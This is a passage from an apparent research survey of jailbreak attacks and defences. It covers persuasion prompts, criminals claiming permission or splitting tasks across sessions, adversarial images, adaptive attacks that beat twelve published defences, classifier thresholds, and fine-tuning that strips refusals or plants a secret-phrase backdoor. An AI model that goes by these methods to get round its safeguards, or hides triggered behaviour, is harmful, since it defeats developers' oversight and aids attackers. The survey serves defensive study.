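| One persuasive rewrite (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Six fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| TAP, counting only non-empty replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, counting only non-empty replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

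The PAIR figures are a rough guide because they come from only part of the request set, and a smaller part for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8. Each TAP result covers a whole search, which tries many prompts for one request. Most of the successful searches took only one or two rounds of rewriting.

The fixed disguises included ciphers, role-play and splitting the request into pieces. Franco ran almost 47,000 such attempts against each model, and 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Those 80 successes covered at most about 1% of the requests in the set. In the other benchmark, a cipher had worked on 42.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two studies used different requests, judges and versions of the attack, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Someone who designs a new disguise for a particular system may still succeed more often than these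 standard ones did.

Under TAP, Fable 5 failed much less often than Opus 4.8 across all attempts, but about equally often across attempts that drew a non-empty reply. Over the two attacks that all three models faced, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply 91% of the time, Fable 5.1 76% and Fable 5 only 56%. Franco interprets the gap under TAP as a difference in how often the models decline to engage. For a user, a blank reply is as good a defence as a refusal, so the unadjusted figures still describe the protection that Fable 5 gives. The adjusted figures better describe what happens once an attacker gets a reply.

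Against persuasion, however, Fable 5.1 did far worse than its predecessor, even among non-empty replies. On requests about psychological manipulation, TAP and PAP together succeeded 45.6% of the time. Part of the increase may be due to the newer attacking model that Franco used against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker wouldn't make a model look safer anywhere, yet TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. That is a fair point, but PAP relies on a single persuasive rewrite, so its success depends entirely on how well the attacker writes. A better attacker could therefore help PAP more than TAP, which searches and corrects its own mistakes. Rerunning the test on Fable 5 with the new attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

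Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate regardless of how many judges had to agree that an attack succeeded. The order of the other two models is less certain because it depends on that number. Opus 4.8 was the weakest of the three when one or two judges were enough, but Fable 5.1 was the weakest when at least three had to agree.

The models also failed on different subjects. TAP and PAP together succeeded on 9.2% of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but on only 0.3% of those to Fable 5 and 1.2% of those to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's launch safeguards for Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, which may account for much of that gap. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, where the attacks succeeded on 21.7% of requests. A single success rate for each model would hide these differences. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), which covers 15 models, suggests that companies publish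 success rates for each family of attack with every model release.

### Persuasion experiments and criminals' prompts

Franco's persuasive prompts came from a language model that was free to write whatever might work. Researchers at the Wharton business school tested simpler prompts based on standard techniques of human persuasion, such as claiming that time was short, that other models had already agreed, or that the user felt like family. In their first experiment, they gave GPT-4o mini two forbidden requests, one for an insult and one about a drug. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone, so any difference should come from the persuasion. Over 28,000 runs, compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug, according to Schneier in *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*.

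Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* by testing three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The test covered 126,000 conversations, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*. The news site gentic.news reports that compliance rose from 35% to 51% and that newer models resisted more.

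A gain of 16 percentage points is less than half of what persuasion achieved with GPT-4o mini, but the difference is hard to interpret unless the requests were equally objectionable. The models also complied about a third of the time without any persuasion, so they don't reliably refuse many of these requests. The experiments are therefore good evidence that wording affects borderline decisions, but weaker evidence about requests that models almost always refuse, such as those for weapons.

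Real attackers don't seem to need much more than this. On August 4, 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence team, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompts that criminals had typed into AI coding assistants. The team recovered the logs from the criminals' own computers, and the tools included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. The analysis reports no sophisticated encoding or other extensive evasion. Most of the time the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied, according to a passage quoted in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* Other users split a project across sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful.

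Claims of permission are plausible in requests for hacking help, because a security tester may need the same help as a criminal. Splitting a project into parts may not count as a jailbreak. The logs come only from criminals whose computers Talos could access, and those criminals may be less careful than others. The logs also don't give a success rate.

The security company Bitsight studied forums, Telegram channels and code repositories between July 2025 and July 2026 and found people experimenting with more elaborate methods, such as obfuscated text, automatic retries and switching between models. This is compatible with the Talos findings, because people on forums discuss many things they never use, and someone whose plain request works has no reason to disguise it. So the Talos logs don't show that advanced attacks fail. They do suggest that, at least for hacking, laboratory success rates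 measured with clever prompts may be a poor guide to how often ordinary criminals get help.

### Pixel attacks on models that read images

Pictures allow a much closer comparison with the older research, because the attacker can use the same algorithm on a chatbot as on a classifier. In a typical vision-language model, one network turns a picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes as it would tokens. Every step from the pixels to the probability of the next word is continuous. The attacker can therefore take the loss L from the text attack, replace the extra tokens s with a picture, and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels.

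Carlini and colleagues attacked closely related models through text and through images. They tried to make Vicuna, an open chatbot, produce a few chosen toxic words, using text attacks that could add 30 tokens to the conversation. The best text attack succeeded 8% of the time. For the image attack, they used projected gradient descent on open vision-language models, including MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, which are both built on Vicuna. This attack succeeded 100% of the time on every system, whatever the user had asked. They set no limit on how much the image could change, but small changes were enough.

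This result shows that pictures are easier to attack than text, and also that some inputs could still make Vicuna produce the toxic words after its safety training, although the text attacks had failed to find any. It doesn't prove that a string of ordinary tokens could have the same effect, since a picture can produce combinations of numbers that no token produces.

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for a single picture that would make a model comply with many harmful requests. They adjusted the picture until MiniGPT-4 gave a high probability to 66 insulting sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. They then paired the picture with each of 40 harmful instructions, took ten answers to each and checked the answers by hand. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful.

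| What accompanied the instruction | Attacks on groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered picture, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Altered picture, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text, 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences contained no instructions for crimes and no disinformation, but the picture made the model more likely to provide both, so it was a universal jailbreak. The model's safety training was weak to begin with. As the first row shows, the model gave harmful answers to half of the requests about violence without any attack. A model built on Llama 2 had stronger safety training and was much safer without an attack, but an altered picture jailbroke it too. On a separate test that prompts models to write toxic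 text, an altered picture raised that model's share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%.

The last row of the table shows a text attack with the same goal, the same number of steps and as many tokens as the picture takes up inside the model. It needed about 12 times as much computation and did worse in every category than the picture that could be altered without limit. On violence and crime, it made the model less likely to help. Part of the reason is that there are far more possible pictures than possible texts. Qi and colleagues calculate that 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow 10¹²⁸ combinations, while the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. They add that better text searches may narrow the gap. GCG, one such search, came out after the method they used.

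The bound ε on how much an image may be changed matters less for chatbots than it did for classifiers, since an attacker who wants a chatbot's help can upload coloured noise. A small change is useful mainly when other people must not notice it, as when an attacker puts the image on a web page for another person's assistant to read.

### Transfer between vision-language models

Attackers who don't have a chatbot's weights have to build a picture on an open model and hope it transfers, as adversarial pictures often do between classifiers. Qi and colleagues found some transfer among their three models. A picture built on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% in a second model that also used Vicuna, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% in the one built on Llama 2. For each pair of models, they reported the strongest of four pictures. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that producing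 more toxic text is not the same as giving useful answers to harmful requests, so these results don't show that a full jailbreak transferred.

They ran a much larger test on more than 40 open vision-language models and scored each answer by the extent to which it was both harmful and helpful. An image optimized against one model always jailbroke that model, generally within 500 steps, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. The image had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image network or the same language model. Optimizing an image against eight models at once, which improves transfer between classifiers, produced an image that jailbroke all eight but failed on every other model.

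The attack pictures transferred only between near-copies of a model. The researchers took models with identical starting weights and trained some of them on extra data. A picture built on the original model scored about 87.5% on that model and between 40% and 60% on the others, which had scored about 15% without an attack. Further training also weakened the effect. When the original model had gone through three rounds of training instead of one, the picture scored about 40%, not much above the roughly 30% this version scored without an attack. With eight near-copies of a target, the attackers could build a picture that worked almost perfectly on most targets, but someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually won't have near-copies of it.

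Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks may fail to transfer between models because the attacker has too many pictures to choose from. The number of possible 20-token suffixes has about 100 digits, whereas the number of possible pictures of the size they used has nearly two million digits. The search can therefore settle on a picture that exploits quirks of one model. This can't fully explain the failure, because attacks on image classifiers do transfer, even though those attackers also have a vast number of pictures to choose from. The way a model connects vision to language probably matters too. When the researchers trained that connection in two stages instead of one, the resulting model was immune to pictures made for the one-stage model, even though both started from the same weights.

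They did not rule out transferable pictures, since they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. Going by their results, altered pictures are for now a serious problem mainly for open-weight models and any system whose weights leak. Closed models may also be vulnerable. According to Qi and colleagues, OpenAI confirmed a similar threat in private tests of the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and added protections before release.

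More recent work has also concentrated on open models. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, describes JaiLIP, an attack from Florida International University that nearly doubled the number of harmful responses in tests on BLIP-2, an open model popular with researchers. Qi and colleagues expect the same weakness in models that take audio input, because sound, like an image, is continuous, but they tested only images. The earlier attack on DeepSpeech partly supports this prediction, though it only had to change a transcription, not overcome a refusal.

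## Defences for language models and how they held up

Developers can try to stop a jailbreak before the prompt reaches the model, inside the model, or after the model has answered. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, divide this path into six stages, from training to a final check on the answer. Most published defences do one of four things:

- Prompt defences add text around the user's request. The text may remind the model of its rules, mark which passages it should trust, or repeat the request after a fetched document so that instructions in the document carry less weight.
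- Training against known attacks shows the model many jailbreaks or injections together with the right response to each.
- Changes to internal representations target the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and choosing a token. Circuit Breakers, a method from 2024, trains a model so that the internal patterns behind harmful text no longer lead to a usable answer, whatever prompt set them off.
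- Safeguard classifiers leave the language model as it is and check what goes in, what comes out, or both.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions attacked twelve published defences of these kinds. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team thought these rates came from weak tests, in which defenders had usually tried either a fixed list of old attack prompts or a general search method such as GCG without adapting it to the defence.

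The team used four kinds of attacker. The three automated ones work in a loop, proposing prompts, scoring the results, and using the best ones to make new proposals. The gradient attack uses the model's gradients to choose tokens. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes the prompts, and training adjusts its weights to favour prompts like those that scored well. The search attack keeps a pool of prompts and has a language model write variations on the most successful. The fourth attacker was a group of more than 500 people who entered the team's online contest. For each defence, the team chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work, gave it plenty of computing power, and checked the successes by hand.

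| Defence | How it works | Tested against | Result of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety text to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts harmful internal representations | Jailbreaks | 100% |
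| StruQ | Trains the model on injection attacks | Prompt injection | Success in every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injection attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Prompt injection | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from a secret task | Prompt injection | Success in every case |
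| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 95% |

On a benchmark's fixed attack prompts, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the two prompt defences at the top of the table and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The new attacks often worked by bypassing the defence's central idea. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's task on the assumption that an injection distracts the model from it. One successful injection presented the malicious action as a step the task required, so repeating the task did not counter it.

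MELON is a defence against prompt injection that runs the model twice, once normally and once with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs take the same action, it flags the action as the result of an injection. A search made without knowledge of this design still succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the normal run. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the success rate rose to 95%.

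Human contestants also beat the defences, producing 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, 69 on MELON and 123 on the detectors under the strictest setting. Many of the texts that fooled the detectors read like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text.

The team tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, so these results apply less to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. They also followed each defence's own test procedure, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is better than its rivals. They wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it took to defeat. The attackers who faced the detectors saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a company would normally hide. An ordinary user who copies a prompt from the internet would do much worse,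 and Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### The resemblance to image defences

Tramèr and colleagues had earlier used adaptive attacks to break all thirteen image defences they chose to test, and Carlini and Tramèr worked on both studies. Image classifiers trained on a fixed or weak set of attacks failed when the attack changed, and so did StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training gave image classifiers real robustness only when developers computed new attacks against the current weights throughout training.

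Adversarial training is hard to apply to language models because it needs strong new attacks for every batch of training data, and token searches such as GCG are far too slow to supply them. The training goal is also less clear, because text has no counterpart to ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image.

Most papers on language-model defences left out adaptive attacks, which had become routine in papers on image defences. Nasr and colleagues say testing is now worse than it was for adversarial examples a decade ago.

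Luo and Han's results show that a fixed set of attacks can easily make a defence look better than it is. They ran 19 attacks on six models, with 5 to 80 tries per request depending on the kind of attack. Three well-known persona prompts, including "Do Anything Now", never succeeded on GPT-4o, while asking directly worked for 7% of requests. A defence tested on GPT-4o with those three prompts would therefore have shown an attack success rate of zero, even if it did nothing. SeqBreak, which disguises the request, succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

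They mainly asked whether defences work better together. Among 15 defences they found no single best one, but some combinations of defences from different stages greatly reduced the attacks' success rate with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. They made most of these comparisons on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, whose weak protection left more room for improvement, and then confirmed the benefit on two newer models. However, they used existing attacks that nobody had redesigned to beat the combinations. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still got through a combination of several detectors. Layering defences therefore seems worthwhile against copied attacks, but these two studies provide little evidence that it stops an attacker who studies the layers.

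### How a safeguard classifier decides

Commercial developers now rely heavily on safeguard classifiers. A typical one reads the user's prompt and the answer so far, and estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful, as a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold the developer set in advance, the system stops the answer or passes the request to a weaker model. Otherwise, the language model keeps writing, and the classifier scores the exchange again as the answer grows.

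The choice of t determines which mistakes the system makes. Suppose a company handles 100,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold t | Harmful exchanges missed | Innocent exchanges blocked | Innocent share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 of 100 | 50 of 99,900 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 15 of 100 | 500 of 99,900 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 2 of 100 | 5,000 of 99,900 | 98% |

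Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 25 more harmful exchanges and blocks 450 more innocent ones, or 18 innocent exchanges for each harmful one. Lowering it again to 0.1 stops only 13 more harmful exchanges and blocks about 346 more innocent ones for each. Because harmful requests are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier mostly blocks innocent exchanges once its threshold is low. Only a better classifier can stop more harmful exchanges while blocking fewer innocent ones.

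The table also doesn't account for people adapting. An attacker whose request scores 0.95 may reword it until the score falls to 0.3. The new version gets past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.1, so a low threshold forces the attacker to disguise the request more thoroughly. Anthropic gave Fable 5 its wide safety margin with this in mind.

A company can tighten its safeguards on one subject while loosening them on another. After the dispute that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, Anthropic accepted more false alarms on coding requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while continuing to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. That figure doesn't measure how many more harmful requests get through.

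Even a better text classifier, at any threshold, cannot distinguish a security tester from a criminal who sends an identical request. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block high-risk requests of this kind until the company has better ways to restrict access to trusted users. Checking who the user is would ease the trade-off between blocking criminals and serving legitimate testers.

### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

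Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the most heavily tested safeguards of this type. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues presented the first version in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues presented its two-stage successor in 2026.

By January 2026 testers had made 198,000 attempts on the newer system over more than 1,700 hours. According to CNAS, they found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the chance of success on each is probably below 3/n, which here is about 1 in 66,000. This bound applies only to attempts like the testers', and a better method can suddenly raise the chance of success. A black-box method published in February 2026 did so. When Zhu and colleagues tried it on Anthropic's deployed classifiers,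 between 92% and 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests got through, depending on the model.

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic released four months later, follow the same two-stage design. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic staff collected harmful exchanges and varied them to resemble the jailbreaks they feared most. They then had automated attackers look for weaknesses in the safeguards, added the attacks to the training data, and repeated the process. This is closer to adversarial training on images than the defences that learned from a fixed list were, though the automated attackers may not find the worst prompt.

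Anthropic expects these classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't expect them to be unbreakable. It plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. Before launch it commissioned or ran many tests, some using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
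| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Single answers, then parts of longer tasks |

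The automated attacker provides the best evidence of progress because Anthropic ran it on several models. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under their usual safeguards, compared with 5% with Fable 5. When blocked, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation, and it could break a task into smaller pieces. Bug bounty participants could not rewind conversations and had no direct programming access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. This makes their failures weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests.

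The last two rows of the table show the same contrast that Nasr and colleagues found. Thirty public jailbreaks all failed against Fable 5, so a company that ran only this test could have reported an attack success rate of 0%. But experts at the UK institute needed only a few hours to develop their own attack, which got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws.

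The February method worked less well against the cybersecurity safeguards than against the biology classifiers. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply it. The company got some single answers and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. The safeguards may have been better, the tasks harder or the time too short, and five days of work by one company is not enough to tell which.

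### Hours, days and universal jailbreaks

In April 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, CNAS reports. With Fable 5, it took the institute a few hours to get single answers and about two more days to find an attack that sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. When Fable 5 was released, the institute's attacks had not reliably made it complete whole tasks.

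In the findings that Anthropic published, the institute warned against treating the difference in times as evidence that Fable 5 was several times harder to break. Its testers had a short window and had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks, so they spent part of the two days learning how to run the test. The times do show that a skilled team could get past the outer protections of both systems in less than a working day.

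Anthropic nevertheless stated in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, after what it described as thousands of hours of testing by governments, outside companies and its own staff. It repeated the claim on June 30. Both the claim and the institute's findings can be true, because Anthropic reserves the word "universal" for a technique that unblocks most or all cybersecurity tasks. The institute's attack fell short of that standard because it worked on single questions in several areas but only sometimes on longer work. The attack on single questions might well qualify under CNAS's looser definition, though the institute did not call it universal.

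The institute was also still improving its attack at launch, so "no universal jailbreak" described only the results up to then. Whether a jailbreak is universal hardly matters to a user who wants one answer about exploiting a flaw, but it matters a great deal for an attack on a company's network, which requires many steps in a row.

Outsiders also dispute such claims. A hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its release, and Anthropic replied that it was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. For the next model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This differs from its assurance about Fable 5, because a jailbreak that unlocked most cybersecurity tasks but was hard to find and use could fall below the critical level on Anthropic's draft severity scale. Anthropic kept strong safeguards on Fable 5.2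 as well. The times for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 don't apply to later models, whose safeguards may be stronger or weaker.

### A classifier in front of the language model

Developers who add a safeguard classifier are relying on the kind of system that researchers have been fooling with adversarial inputs since 2013. To get a harmful answer out of a protected model M, an attacker needs a prompt x that meets two conditions:

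g(x, M(x)) < t and J(M(x), P) = true.

The first means that the safeguard lets the exchange through, and the second means that the answer still fulfils the harmful request P. Biggio and colleagues solved a very similar problem when they altered malicious PDF files to get past a detector without breaking the files. The altered files didn't need to look like the originals, and a rewritten prompt doesn't either. In both cases the file or the answer must still do what the attacker wants, which limits the change.

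The second condition helps the defender somewhat, because a heavy disguise that lowers g may also confuse the language model. This protection shrinks as models improve.

Secrecy helps the defender more. Someone with a classifier's weights can follow its gradient, and Nasr and colleagues' attackers could at least see whether a new prompt had lowered the detector's score. A user of a closed chatbot learns only whether the system blocked the request. If it blocks a thousand versions in a row, the attacker cannot easily tell which came closest to getting through. The February method can overcome this obstacle, but it takes many attempts.

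Those attempts leave a record, so a company can see a burst of blocked requests and ban the account behind them. By contrast, a researcher who downloads an image classifier can run 10,000 steps of an attack without anyone noticing. Bans make an attack harder but don't limit the total number of attempts, because attackers can open more accounts. A company can also retrain its classifier after it learns of a successful technique, as Anthropic did within weeks of Amazon's report. Researchers usually publish an image defence as one fixed version, and attackers can then take as long as they like to break it.

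All of these advantages depend on the company running the model itself, and they disappear when it releases the weights.

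## Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without safeguard classifiers and can retrain it at will. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker pairs requests x₁, x₂, … with the answers a₁, a₂, … that the model should learn to give. Training then looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

Σᵢ −ln p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ).

Fine-tuning a model to remove refusals uses the same loss as developers' supervised fine-tuning, so standard training software can carry out the attack. Weights are continuous, unlike tokens, so gradient descent works as well for an attacker as for a developer.

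Rando and colleagues describe an attacker who can change a model's weights as strictly more powerful than one who can only change its inputs, because the first attacker can also write any prompt. The retrained model can get worse at other tasks, as long as it gives the harmful information. The attacker also has to succeed only once, because the altered model then answers plain requests and anyone can copy its weights.

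An attacker gains nothing by retraining an image classifier to be wrong, whereas a language model without refusals can still give the help the attacker wants. Researchers therefore have no reason to measure a classifier's accuracy after an attacker has retrained it, and RobustBench has no equivalent of the success rates below.

### The first experiments

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear evidence of how little retraining an attacker needs. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI keeps secret. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which trains the model on examples that customers upload.

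They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in eleven categories. GPT-4 rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got a 5. The figures before fine-tuning vary because the experiments used different system prompts.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before, after | Llama 2: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
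| 10 examples of obedience with no harmful content (best run) | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The same attack on Llama 2 took five weight updates. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, and ten examples are far too few to teach a model about eleven kinds of harm. The models must therefore already have had most of what they needed to answer, and the training mainly stopped them from refusing.

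Later methods need even less training data. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes one that removes refusals using a single prompt, without an example answer, and leaves the model about as useful as before. Other methods use no training examples and instead edit or delete the parts of the network that produce refusals.

### Losing refusals by accident

The Alpaca and Dolly datasets contain everyday tasks, and people fine-tune models on them to make the models more helpful. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original developer's safety training and never notices that the refusals have weakened.

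Three years later, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested which harmless datasets do this. The experiments covered seven chat models, with three training runs for each combination of model and dataset. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusals the most. In LoRA runs, Alpaca weakened them in all 21, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of programming instructions in 15 of 21. The median rise in compliance with harmful requests was 22 percentage points for both Alpaca and Dolly, and 15 for the programming set. Training on a narrow task usually changed compliance by a few points, but school mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Retraining all the weights weakened refusals more than LoRA did,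 and left models complying with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

Even runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples, ended up a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. A company that tests one retrained model therefore can't assume that another trained on the same data will be equally safe.

Qi and colleagues added examples of refusals to the training data. With 100 of them alongside the 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, adding refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. This method helps honest users and companies that run fine-tuning services, but someone who retrains downloaded weights to remove refusals will leave these examples out.

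Fine-tuning can also damage a model without removing its refusals. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans describes a model that developed broadly bad behaviour after training on code with hidden security flaws. It still refused most harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could miss this damage.

### Fine-tuning services and data screening

A company that runs a fine-tuning service has more control than one that releases its weights, because it can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and monitor its answers. In 2023 these checks were weak. OpenAI's screen flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. Three public moderation tools each flagged 4% to 17% of the requests in these examples and 17% to 27% of the answers.

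When the team used GPT-4 to judge the same 100 examples, it flagged all of them, so a stricter screen was possible at the time. But GPT-4 and the other tools flagged none of the ten obedience examples. Neither those examples nor the Alpaca dataset contains harmful content for a screen to detect.

Testing a fine-tuned model can miss a hidden trigger that turns off its refusals. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. Without the phrase, the model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful test requests, not far above the original model's 1.8%. With the phrase, the rate was 63.3%. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

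They told OpenAI about their results before publication, and companies have since had time to improve their checks. But *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that models from several major developers were still vulnerable through moderated fine-tuning services. The method trains a model to comply with a jailbreak, and the resulting models scored close to the maximum for harmfulness. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better as training material, which suggests that the two kinds of attack are related. The paper calls the refusals of any model that customers can fine-tune "illusory". That was fair for the services tested in mid-2025, but companies can change their checks at any time, so the result may not hold in late 2026.

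Better screening of training data may not be enough, because data with nothing objectionable in it can still have harmful effects. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme gave one model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could spread the same way, but only when both models started from the same base model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a screen and still make a model misaligned.

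Screening still stops crude attacks, and a company that hosts the retrained model can put a safeguard classifier in front of it. Neither control works for open-weight models, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, so any protection has to be in the weights.

### Training weights to resist tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build weights that would withstand retraining. Their method, TAR, adapts the idea behind adversarial training for images. Instead of attacking each picture and training on the result, the developer attacks the model's own weights:

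min over θ of [ λ₁ · average over attacks A of L_safe(A(θ)) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ) ].

Here A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack. L_safe is low when the attacked model is still safe, and L_keep is low when the released model keeps its ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's dangerous knowledge. Each round of TAR then runs a short simulated attack, measures the attacked model's safety with the loss L_safe, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will do less damage. The choice of L_safe mattered a lot. Raising the attacker's loss failed, because the loss jumped in the first few steps of an attack and then fell back. Training the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over possible next tokens worked better.

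Tamirisa and colleagues tested three protected versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each against 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks. They measured the models' dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but less sensitive material, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | General knowledge: no defence, TAR |
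|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

After the same attacks, a model protected by the best rival method scored 61.3% on biosecurity, so TAR looked like a large advance. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It did much less to protect refusals. After retraining, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on a model with TAR and 72.5% of the time on one with ordinary safety training.

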